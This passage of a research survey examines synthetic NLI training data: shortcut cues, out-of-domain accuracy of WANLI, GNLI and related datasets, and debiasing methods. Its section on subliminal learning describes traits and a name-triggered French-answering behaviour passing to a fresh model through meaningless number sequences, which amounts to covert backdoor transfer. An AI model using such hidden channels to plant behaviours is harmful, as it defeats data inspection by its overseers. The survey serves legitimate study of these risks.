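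Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers are more confident because a generator that is given the label before it writes produces texts that clearly belong to their class. Writing to a given label also produces many of the cues that give away the label in NLI data. Extra confidence isn't an error, though, and the audit doesn't identify which features of the text caused it. Wu and colleagues also didn't audit an NLI model, where the features might lie in the relationship between two sentences.

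### Signals unrelated to the content

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that have no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the standard experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model:

1. A system prompt tells the model that it loves cats.
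2. The model continues thousands of short number sequences, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt.
5. They ask this copy to name its favourite animal, using 50 different questions.

After training on 25,800 sequences, one version of the copy answered "cat" 87% of the time. Another version, trained on the same sequences with a different fine-tuning method, did so 3% of the time.

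A trait usually passes only if the generator and the trained model start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. In an experiment called phantom transfer, the generator answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number sequences, and the preference can pass to a different base model. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, so it probably passes through their content.

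### Why the starting point matters

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use a small image classifier to explain the role of a shared starting point. The network has a shared body and two output layers, one for recognising digits and one whose outputs have no assigned meaning. One copy of the network trains on labelled pictures of handwritten digits. A second copy starts from the same initial weights and trains only on random noise, learning to match the first copy's unassigned outputs. The second copy still recognises digits much better than chance.

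In the simplest version of their argument, each copy takes one small training step. Let *v* be the change in the digit outputs that would reduce the first copy's error fastest. The first copy's step alters the shared body, which changes its meaningless outputs in proportion to Mᵀ*v*. The matrix M describes how the two sets of outputs are linked through the shared body. When the second copy learns to match those outputs, its own digit outputs change in proportion to MMᵀ*v*. To see whether this change points in the right direction, take its product with *v*:

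*v*ᵀMMᵀ*v* = |Mᵀ*v*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the second copy's step either reduces the error on digits or leaves it unchanged. If the copies start from different weights, two different matrices replace M and Mᵀ, and the product can be negative. Real training takes many steps, which breaks the exact symmetry, but the researchers argue that part of the effect survives. In their experiments with digits, transfer occurred only when the copies started from the same weights.

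### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

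Feng and colleagues tested this claim five months later, choosing the best learning rate for each rank. The peak at medium ranks disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 500,000 sequences, fine-tuning all the weights also transferred it strongly. So the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, although LoRA makes it appear with much less data.

Nief and colleagues' second finding, that transfer depends on the prompt, still stands. They trained one model on sequences from a wolf-loving generator, using Qwen's default system prompt. The model named the wolf 50% of the time when tested with the same system prompt and 13% of the time without one, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing, so they didn't test this dependence. It may not limit transfer much in NLI, because a classifier usually receives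 its input in the same format during training and use.

### Could a shortcut pass this way?

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a trait that resembles a shortcut more than a favourite animal does, because it links a response to a cue. They trained a Qwen model to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, then had it write number sequences. They trained another copy of the base model on about 90,000 of these sequences. This second model answered in French on 23.5% of the prompts with women's names and on none of the others, although it had seen neither names nor French during this training.

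That result came from training on the generator's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers themselves. With the numbers alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. Synthetic NLI datasets normally contain only text and labels, and they have far fewer than 4.5 million examples.

The skill of counting letters passed on more easily. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Qwen on 11,000 of the trained model's answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, and a variant of the method reached 60%. A control model fine-tuned on the original Qwen's answers stayed at 27%. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, did no better than its own control after fine-tuning on the letter-counting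 Qwen's answers.

If a rule such as "negation means contradiction" could pass through unrelated text, removing giveaway words from a dataset wouldn't be enough to stop it. But most NLI projects use different base models for the generator and the trained model. For example, WANLI used GPT-3 to generate pairs and trained RoBERTa on them, while GNLI used PaLM models to generate pairs and trained T5. Zhang and Pavlick's experiment is an exception, since both of its models started from Llama 2. However, its generated pairs also contained visible word overlap, so any hidden signal would be hard to separate from the content.

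Such pairings could become more common, because models seem to learn better from closely related models. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on text from four sources, its own text helped most, followed by text from a larger Qwen 2.5 model. Text from Qwen 3, which is stronger but was trained differently, helped less, and text from a Llama model helped least and often did harm. A team that chooses a generator from the same family as the model it is training may also make subliminal learning more likely. Researchers could test for subliminal learning in NLI by training a generator to follow the lexical overlap heuristic and having it write number sequences. They could then fine-tune a copy of the generator's base model on those sequences and compare it with a control on HANS.

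## What machine-written training data does to out-of-domain accuracy

Training on machine-written pairs can make a model more accurate on unfamiliar test sets, even when the pairs contain giveaways, but it can also make the model less accurate. The result depends on how varied and difficult the pairs are, how accurate their labels are, and which model is trained on them.

### WANLI in place of MNLI

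Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several training sets and tested each model on eight outside datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on four of them.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Adversarial NLI | QNLI | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 52.7 | 68.5 |
| MNLI, with 103,000 pairs swapped for WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1 | 36.5 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
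| MNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 81.4 | 72.7 |

The model trained on WANLI beat the one trained on MNLI on all eight test sets, with about a quarter of the training data. Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered accuracy on seven of the eight and raised it by less than a point on FEVER-NLI. Combining WANLI with Adversarial NLI worked better. Adding WANLI to the Adversarial NLI training set raised accuracy from 80.6% to 88.6% on HANS and from 55.2% to 56.6% on the Adversarial NLI test set.

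The gain on HANS is good evidence that WANLI weakened the lexical overlap heuristic. Liu and colleagues give only the overall score, but half of the HANS pairs are entailed and half are not. A model that scores 89.3% overall must get at least 78.6% of the non-entailed pairs right, even if it makes no mistakes on the entailed ones. For the MNLI model, the same calculation gives a minimum of 56.2%. Models trained on MNLI usually get nearly all the entailed pairs right, so its score on the non-entailed pairs was probably close to that minimum.

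The gain on Adversarial NLI is less convincing, because some of its examples were written to fool RoBERTa models trained partly on MNLI. No examples were written to fool T5 models, which also did better on this test when trained on WANLI than on MNLI, but by 5 to 8 points, compared with 9 for RoBERTa. On QNLI, whose hypotheses are questions, the model trained on MNLI barely beat guessing.

WANLI differs from MNLI in how its pairs were selected as well as in how they were written. Liu and colleagues chose pairs that were hard for a RoBERTa model to classify, and people labelled them all. The results show only that machine-written text can make good training data when the pairs are selected and labelled this way.

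### GNLI and the size of the trained model

GNLI is a stricter test because a language model wrote the labels as well as the text. Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes on GNLI and on older datasets. The table shows the models' average ROC AUC, multiplied by 100, on the 11 datasets in TRUE.

| Training data | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
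|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.48 | 77.84 | 82.79 |
| Adversarial NLI | 51.77 | 81.46 | 82.98 |
| WANLI | 65.21 | 79.72 | 83.72 |
| All three mixed | 65.33 | 82.20 | 85.69 |
| GNLI | 72.06 | 84.72 | 85.75 |

GNLI's lead over the mixture shrinks from 6.7 points for the smallest model to 2.5 for the middle one and 0.06 for the largest. A team that needs a small, fast checker would therefore gain much more from GNLI than one that can run an 11-billion-parameter model.

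T5 models of every size did better on every dataset in TRUE when trained on GNLI than when trained on MNLI, although GNLI's generator had learned to write hypotheses from MNLI. The amount of data doesn't explain this, since a version of GNLI cut to the size of MNLI did about as well. The premises might explain it, because half of them are paragraphs averaging 60 words, which makes them more like the documents in TRUE. The generator's knowledge might too. FLAN-PaLM is far larger than any T5 model and, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, had already been trained on NLI tasks, so a small T5 model may have learned things from FLAN-PaLM's labels that it wouldn't learn from MNLI. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

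Hosseini and colleagues didn't report results on HANS. The closest dataset in TRUE is PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. T5-large scored 84.6 on PAWS after training on GNLI and 75.8 after training on MNLI, so GNLI doesn't seem to have made the model rely more on word overlap. But models trained on the mixture of older datasets scored higher on PAWS than those trained on GNLI at all three model sizes.

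Data made for one purpose can also produce better results than general data. When Hosseini and colleagues trained T5-XXL on TrueTeacher's machine-labelled summaries, the model averaged 88.06 on TRUE, 2.3 points more than when they trained it on GNLI.

### Each dataset is usually best on its own test

Hosseini and colleagues also tested every model on the test or validation sets of all four NLI datasets. The table shows percent accuracy. The last column uses the 490 GNLI pairs that people labelled.

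| Model | Training data | MNLI | Adversarial NLI | WANLI | GNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | MNLI | 83.4 | 31.3 | 56.5 | 75.3 |
| | Adversarial NLI | 70.4 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 67.1 |
| | WANLI | 60.4 | 36.4 | 72.6 | 57.8 |
| | GNLI | 82.2 | 33.0 | 56.6 | 77.1 |
| T5-large | MNLI | 90.8 | 40.2 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| | Adversarial NLI | 86.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 81.2 |
| | WANLI | 81.1 | 48.0 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
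| | GNLI | 90.6 | 45.7 | 65.1 | 83.7 |
| T5-XXL | MNLI | 92.1 | 55.4 | 65.9 | 83.3 |
| | Adversarial NLI | 90.0 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 82.9 |
| | WANLI | 84.6 | 60.0 | 86.5 | 81.8 |
| | GNLI | 91.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 | 82.7 |

Training on a dataset gives the best result on that dataset's own test set, except for GNLI at the largest model size. The GNLI test set has only 490 pairs, so the differences between its top scores are within the margin of error. Models trained on WANLI do well on the eight outside tests, but training on WANLI instead of MNLI lowers accuracy on MNLI by 23 points for T5-small and by 7.5 points even for T5-XXL.

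On MNLI's test set, models trained on GNLI score within about a point of models trained on MNLI, even though GNLI contains no MNLI pairs. GNLI's generator may have reproduced the inference task, the habits of MNLI's crowd workers, or both, and this score isn't enough to determine which.

Some figures in the WANLI column are too high to take at face value. T5-large scored 92.1%, and 96.8% when trained on WANLI and GNLI together. On the same test, Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 75.4%, and T5-XXL, which has 14 times as many parameters as T5-large, scored 86.5%.

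WANLI's labels also limit how well a model can score on its test set, because most disagreements between reviewers were settled at random. The reviewers' agreement was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Given the proportions of the three labels, they chose the same label for about 76% of the pairs. A model can't predict a random choice, so if it got all the pairs they agreed on right and half of the rest, it would score about 88%. Scores of 92% and 97% most likely mean that some of the test pairs were in the training data, although another error is possible. Scores for models that didn't train on WANLI look normal.

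### Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset

WANLI and GNLI replace human-written data entirely. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* tests a cheaper option, replacing only a small part. Stacey and colleagues used commercial models that customers can fine-tune but not download. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 SNLI pairs, which cost about $5 for GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the results of five runs.

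Fine-tuning alone did harm. The table shows each model's accuracy on SNLI and the two groups of outside test sets, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | SNLI | Challenging sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

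Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on SNLI but fell by 5 to 11 points on the challenging sets, a loss that testing only on SNLI would miss. Increasing the SNLI data from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI from 92.2% to 92.8%, but lowered it on the easier sets from 81.0% to 79.2% and left it unchanged on the challenging ones.

The drop in accuracy may not be due only to patterns in SNLI. Before fine-tuning, the models saw three solved examples and reasoned step by step, but afterward they gave a label without reasoning. Gemini's accuracy on COPA-NLI, which tests cause and effect, fell from 92.3% to 75.8%, and some of that drop may have come from answering without reasoning. A fairer comparison would have tested the original models without reasoning too.

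Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 1,500 of the 10,000 SNLI pairs, either with synthetic pairs or with harder pairs from the rest of SNLI. GPT-4o-mini wrote the synthetic pairs before any fine-tuning. One researcher read 50 pairs of each kind, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 and looked for wrong labels.

| Replacement pairs | Difficulty | Wrong labels | Challenging sets | Easier sets |
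|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 4% | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Synthetic, short and simple | 3.40 | 4% | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Synthetic, long and complex | 4.52 | 12% | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| SNLI, rated difficult by GPT-4o-mini | 4.44 | 16% | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| SNLI, where the fine-tuned model was least certain | 5.26 | 24% | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| SNLI, where the fine-tuned model was wrong | 5.92 | 54% | 59.4 | 78.6 |

Every kind of synthetic data raised accuracy on the easier sets, by 2.6 to 3.7 points. Replacing the same number of pairs with random ones from SNLI lowered accuracy by half a point, so the gain comes from the synthetic pairs. But the best result, 83.3%, only returns GPT-4o-mini to its accuracy before fine-tuning. On the challenging sets, no mixture restored the model's original accuracy of 64.8%.

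### Variety

The gain on the easier sets probably comes from variety, which SNLI's photo captions lack. The prompts for the short synthetic pairs covered 51 other kinds of text, such as a conversation in a pub, orders on a submarine or instructions for an electrical appliance.

When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI, which already covers five genres, adding the short synthetic pairs barely changed accuracy on the easier sets (85.55% with them and 85.60% without). Three of those sets were out-of-domain tests in both the SNLI and MNLI experiments: FEVER-NLI, SciTail and the part of Havaldar and colleagues' dataset without implied entailments. GPT-4o-mini averaged 74.7% on these three after training on SNLI, 80.0% on SNLI with the short synthetic pairs, and 81.6% on MNLI. Adding up to 1,500 machine-written pairs to SNLI therefore improved accuracy about three quarters as much as switching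 to MNLI, a more varied human-written dataset.

Synthetic pairs about MNLI's own genres raised accuracy on MNLI no more than pairs about other subjects did. Half of the average gain from the short pairs came from SciTail, a set of science questions turned into NLI pairs, where accuracy rose by 9 points.

Gekhman and colleagues saw a similar benefit from variety across languages. They trained a multilingual model to check summaries and then added 100,000 synthetic examples. Examples in English alone improved its results in 32 of 45 languages. The same number of examples spread over English, French, Spanish and German improved its results in 35 languages, and the average AUC was 1.5 points higher.

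### Difficulty

On the challenging sets, simple synthetic pairs slightly lowered accuracy overall. The largest loss was on implied entailments. In one example, the premise describes neighbours whispering as a woman tosses an empty crisp packet onto her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike how she neglects her property. The premise never states this, but most readers would accept it. GPT-4o-mini got 61.4% of implied entailments right after training on SNLI alone and 52.0% with the short synthetic pairs. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

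Every pair in that test is an entailment, so the model was rejecting more of them. On the rest of the same dataset, its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.8%. The model may have learned from the simple synthetic pairs to accept only hypotheses stated outright in the premise. That would be a new shortcut, one that helps on most ordinary test pairs.

The long and complex pairs avoided this loss. Each premise has four sentences, and most hypotheses depend on more than one of them. Accuracy on implied entailments returned to 61.4%, and accuracy on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI rose by 2 to 3 points. Almost all of the average gain on the challenging sets comes from those three rounds, whose premises are also several sentences long. Length explains part of the gain, since long but simple pairs also helped on the first two rounds. On the third round, though, the simple pairs lowered accuracy from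 55.4% to 52.6%, while the complex pairs raised it to 57.4%.

Difficult human-written pairs helped about as much as synthetic ones. Choosing the SNLI pairs on which the fine-tuned model was least certain raised accuracy on the challenging sets by 1.5 points over five runs, which wasn't statistically significant. Over 20 runs, the gain was smaller, at 0.9 points, but significant. Replacing two or three times as many pairs removed some or all of the gain. Stacey and colleagues also joined three hypotheses about the same premise into one, which gained 1.2 points. A team that cares mainly about hard cases may therefore not need a generator, although synthetic pairs also help on the easier sets.

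Difficulty may also explain much of WANLI's success, since Liu and colleagues selected for difficult examples. They measured how similar in meaning the premise and hypothesis of each pair were. This similarity is a good clue to the label in MNLI but a much weaker one in WANLI, where it is almost the same for neutral pairs and contradictions. A model trained on WANLI therefore gains less from checking whether two sentences are about the same thing.

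### Accurate labels

Difficult pairs are also harder to label. More than half of the SNLI pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong had doubtful labels, which would explain why training on them didn't help.

Stacey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each synthetic pair eight times and kept only the pairs for which all eight labels agreed. This filter made little difference for simple pairs. For long and complex pairs, training with the filtered data gave 60.9% accuracy on the challenging sets. Without the filter, accuracy was 58.6%, below the 59.6% from training on SNLI alone. Most of the drop without the filter was on implied entailments.

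Lago and colleagues found a related pattern in 2026 in sentiment analysis. They trained RoBERTa on film reviews with five possible ratings. With human data, it scored 58% on similar reviews and 57% on reviews from another source, Yelp. With the same amount of data from any of four language models, it scored 38% to 43% on the film reviews and 38% to 44% on Yelp. Synthetic examples that RoBERTa usually classified correctly during training tended to be the most useful, and the hardest ones did worse. Ambiguous pairs were valuable in WANLI, but people had checked its labels, and without that check an example may be hard simply because its label is wrong.

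Kannangara and Dutta's 2026 method for NLI also depends on how reliable the labels are. It gives more weight to pairs on which the larger model's predictions stay stable. Compared with using paraphrases alone, this weighting raised their Qwen model's accuracy from 77.0% to 80.6% on SNLI and from 52.8% to 55.0% on HANS. It changed DeBERTa's accuracy by less than a percentage point on both tests.

### Synthetic errors that look unlike real ones

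Gekhman and colleagues compared training data for summary checkers, and their results show how badly a gain can fail to carry over. The table shows the average AUC of their larger T5 model, trained on Adversarial NLI plus synthetic examples based on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| Added data | How the method makes inconsistent summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|---|
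| None | – | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| DocNLI | Replaces words or names in a human-written summary | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | Negates a sentence from the article, or swaps its names, pronouns or numbers | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| FactEdit | Blanks out phrases in a human-written summary and fills them with a model's less likely guesses | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | Replaces phrases in a human-written summary with others from the article or with invented ones | 87.8 | 75.4 |
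| TrueTeacher | Collects summaries that models wrote and has FLAN-PaLM label them | 87.9 | 86.0 |

On articles from the same source as the training data, Falsesum and TrueTeacher look equally good. On BBC articles, adding Falsesum to the training data gives a score almost 10 points lower than adding no machine-generated data. When Adversarial NLI is left out of the training data, the score with Falsesum falls further, to 69.7.

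Shortcuts are a likely reason. FactCC's consistent examples are sentences copied or paraphrased from the article, so a model can learn that copied text is consistent. That rule doesn't help with the BBC summaries, which rarely copy whole sentences. A model trained on data from the other three editing methods may learn to spot the edit instead of checking the facts. In one example, FactEdit changed "responding to flooding call" to "responding rescue", which is bad grammar but not a factual error. TrueTeacher uses mistakes that summarisation models actually made, but those models were trained on BBC summaries, which probably helped its BBC result.

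Gekhman and colleagues also tested how much of TrueTeacher's advantage over Falsesum comes from its labels and how much from its text. On TRUE's summary datasets, training on Falsesum gave an average score of 80.8. Having FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's examples raised this to 85.3. Training on TrueTeacher's summaries with enough labels flipped to match Falsesum's error rate gave 85.5, and TrueTeacher's own text and labels together gave 86.4. The researchers conclude that text and labels matter about equally. But the test probably understates the value of good labels, because they flipped labels at random. Random errors are easier for a model to ignore than Falsesum's, which follow from the way it edits text.

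The training labels didn't have to be perfect. People agreed with 89 of 100 TrueTeacher labels, and a filter that raised label accuracy didn't improve the trained model. The T5 model trained on all 1.4 million examples plus Adversarial NLI averaged 87.8. FLAN-PaLM, which supplied the labels and is about 50 times larger, averaged 84.9.

### The choice of trained model

The same method can help one model and hurt another. Stacey and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R.

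| Model | Challenging sets: SNLI only | Short and simple | Long and complex | Easier sets: SNLI only | Short and simple | Long and complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.9 | 64.4 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Command R | 59.5 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 |

Synthetic data helped all three models on the easier sets. On the challenging sets, the complex pairs helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini but not Command R. This may be because Stacey and colleagues, to save time, trained Command R on GPT-4o-mini's pairs, while they trained the other two models on their own. Models seem to learn better from text that they or a closely related model wrote, but the experiment didn't test whether this explains the difference. Gemini's largest gain on a challenging set was 7 points, on implied entailments. An earlier Gemini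 model wrote that test set, so some of the gain may come from a shared style.

Adding machine-written data can also hurt a small model. When GNLI was added to Adversarial NLI's training data, T5-small's accuracy on Adversarial NLI fell from 48.3% to 37.9%, while the results of the two larger models hardly changed. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that T5-small is too small to learn from both datasets. But paraphrases helped Kannangara and Dutta's DeBERTa model more than their much larger Qwen model, so size isn't the only factor. Qwen nearly caught up when it had more data. With the weighting method, increasing the number of original pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised its accuracy on HANS from 53.2% to 66.2%, 2 points below DeBERTa's.

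Changing the model often affects out-of-domain accuracy more than changing the data. Stacey and colleagues trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI pairs. These encoders matched the commercial models on SNLI, at about 93%, but scored 42% to 48% on the challenging sets, where the commercial models scored 59% to 66% with 10,000 pairs. These scores are averages, and the weight of Adversarial NLI in them exaggerates the gap for RoBERTa. Even so, the best encoder was 11 points behind the weakest commercial model, while the best synthetic data added less than 3 points.

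## Ways of removing shortcuts from machine-written data

Researchers can counter a shortcut while generating the pairs, choosing which to keep, training the model, or using it to classify new pairs. More complex prompts and human review, as in WANLI, improve the data in general, while the methods below target particular shortcuts. Researchers developed most of these methods for crowd-written datasets and have tried only a few on machine-written pairs.

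### Filtering out pairs that strengthen a give-away

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write SNLI-style pairs in the order premise, label, hypothesis, and did the same for MNLI. Many of the generated hypotheses didn't fit their labels, so the researchers also penalised GPT-2 for giving each training pair's hypothesis a high probability when the label was wrong. They then kept only the generated pairs for which a RoBERTa model trained on the original dataset gave the intended label a probability above 95%.

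The next step was to remove give-aways, using the *z* score of Gardner and colleagues. The features included every word and every pair of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise, and the label predicted by a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter builds a new dataset in batches:

1. Compute *z* for every feature and label in the dataset built so far.
2. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest *z*.
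3. Reject any pair in the next batch that has a feature on the list for its own label.
4. Add the remaining pairs and repeat.

If "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions that contain the word but still accepts entailments and neutral pairs that do. The link between the word and the contradiction label weakens until other features have stronger links to that label.

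This filter would have rejected about 85% of GPT-2's SNLI-style pairs, and only 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs pass it. To have fewer pairs rejected, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the SNLI pairs that passed, and penalised it for the words that made the others fail. Of the 5 million pairs it then generated, about 2 million passed RoBERTa's check, and 0.8 million of those also passed the filter.

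The table shows percent accuracy for BERT. The first two columns are for models trained on versions of SNLI, and the other three for models trained on versions of MNLI. "Hard" pairs are those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI, hard | MNLI | MNLI, hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered generated pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
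| Both filtered | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

Accuracy on HANS rises by 13 points, about seven times the standard error of the gain over five runs. A model that scores 67.7% overall must get at least 35% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with at least 9% for the original model. Filtering the original data too lowers BERT's accuracy by 2.4 points on ordinary SNLI pairs, where the shortcuts help.

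Wu and colleagues also trained BERT on the component datasets separately, which shows which ones produce the gain. Each SNLI-style training set below has 549,000 pairs, except the filtered SNLI.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| SNLI, filtered (127,000 pairs) | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Generated, labels unchecked | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Generated, labels checked | 88.6 | 80.4 |
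| Generated, labels checked, filtered | 88.1 | 80.7 |
| SNLI and generated, both filtered | 87.6 | 82.4 |

When the training data was entirely generated, checking the labels helped far more than filtering out pairs with shortcuts, which changed accuracy on hard pairs by less than the variation between runs. The filter helped when it was applied to SNLI and generated pairs replaced the ones it removed.

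Wu and colleagues warn that adding GPT-2's unrepaired output to SNLI would strengthen the dataset's spurious correlations. Yet BERT's accuracy on hard pairs was 80.8% with that output and 80.3% without it, so adding it did no measurable harm on this test.

Stronger models gained less from the repair. RoBERTa-large improved by 2.9 points on HANS but by only 0.3 on MNLI's hard development pairs.

### How far balancing can go

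The filter doesn't remove every correlation. In SNLI, the highest *z* falls from over 400 to about 17, still far above the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues use. New features also move up the ranking, with "championship" now among the strongest signs of neutral and "york yankees" among the strongest signs of contradiction.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argue that stricter balancing can't solve the problem of shortcuts. Suppose a training set for judging reviews has four examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases and score 100% on them. It will get "not very good" wrong, because that contains "very good", which it memorised as positive.

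Balancing word pairs as well would prevent this, but it can also destroy the task. For example, if the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, the pair determines the answer, but neither digit helps on its own. Balancing the pairs would make each one appear equally often with both answers, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text. NLI is especially vulnerable because its labels depend on combinations of premise and hypothesis.

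Schwartz and Stanovsky also think models need some of these correlations. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader assumes so unless the text suggests otherwise. A model that has never learned this default will do worse when the context is incomplete. They make an exception for social biases, where a model shouldn't fall back on a stereotype. Their recommended alternatives to more balancing are to add training examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, to let models decline to answer, and to do less fine-tuning on large datasets.

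Researchers who filter only selected features can accept most of this argument. Wu and colleagues filter features that they consider independent of the task, and keep the combinations of premise and hypothesis words that an NLI model needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they object to the goal of removing all of them.

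Some of the selected features are relevant to the task, though. The word "not" often does change the label, and word overlap is weak but real evidence of entailment. Somebody also has to choose the features, and *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) objects that changing a dataset requires knowing how its biases work, while new datasets contain unknown biases that are hard to separate. Using a hypothesis-only BERT's prediction as a feature partly answers this objection because it covers patterns in the hypothesis that nobody has identified, but it can't cover unidentified patterns that involve the premise.

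### Counterfactual pairs

Researchers can also weaken a shortcut by adding examples in which the same words appear with a different label. Román Jaimes did this in December 2025 for the 20 word pairs most closely tied to each label in SNLI, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini edited the premise to produce a new label and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one example, the hypothesis is that two boys are outside, and the edit moves their trampoline indoors. Both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to accept each edit.

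This produced 14,631 new pairs to go with the 14,631 originals. An ELECTRA-small model, already trained on SNLI, then trained on these pairs for three more epochs. In a second version, called dynamic balanced sampling, each epoch also included a new random sample of 29,262 SNLI pairs.

The main measure is consistency, the percentage of pairs of original and edited examples for which the model gets both right. A hypothesis-only model scores zero because the hypothesis is the same in both.

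| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on the edited test set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then originals and edits only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then originals, edits and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The fresh samples restore most of the lost SNLI accuracy without reducing consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. The label proportions may also contribute, because only a sixth of the added pairs are neutral.

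The 17.5-point gain in consistency is weak evidence of how the model would do on other data. The test set has 468 original pairs and 468 edits, made with the same models, prompts and kinds of give-away as the training pairs. None of the edits is neutral, so a model could learn that text in GPT-5-mini's style is never neutral. For entailments, the prompt also instructed GPT-5-mini to confirm the hypothesis's details explicitly in the premise. For example, it inserted "tall" into a premise to make "A tall human standing" true. Edits like this increase word overlap in entailed pairs, so a repair for give-away words might strengthen the lexical overlap heuristic, which could be checked by testing on HANS.

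Training on contrast sets raises similar doubts. When Lin added 3,000 pairs edited by Gemini 1.5 Pro to SNLI's training set, accuracy on a second set of Gemini edits rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. The new model corrected errors on 4.7% of that set but made new ones on 1.7%, mostly on neutral pairs. For example, it labeled a pair as entailment when the premise said that boys were playing with Lego and the hypothesis said that they were developing their spatial reasoning. Accuracy on SNLI's test set barely changed, but Lin had made the training edits from that test set, so even this comparison doesn't use independent test data.

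Petrov trained a model on a fifth of the rule-generated contrast pairs. Accuracy on the rest rose from 74.9% to 90.7%, while SNLI accuracy fell by half a point. Most of the gain came from the first 1,500 pairs. The same rules generated the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned patterns specific to those rules, as BERT did when McCoy and colleagues trained it on HANS templates.

### Training alongside a biased model

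Product-of-experts training leaves the dataset unchanged and reduces how much a model learns from pairs that a shortcut already solves. It needs a second, deliberately biased model. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), this model sees only the hypothesis. During training, the two models' predictions are combined:

p′ = softmax(log *p* + β log *b*)

*p* and *b* are the label probabilities from the main model and the biased model, and β sets the biased model's influence. The training loss depends on p′. After training, researchers discard the biased model and use *p* alone.

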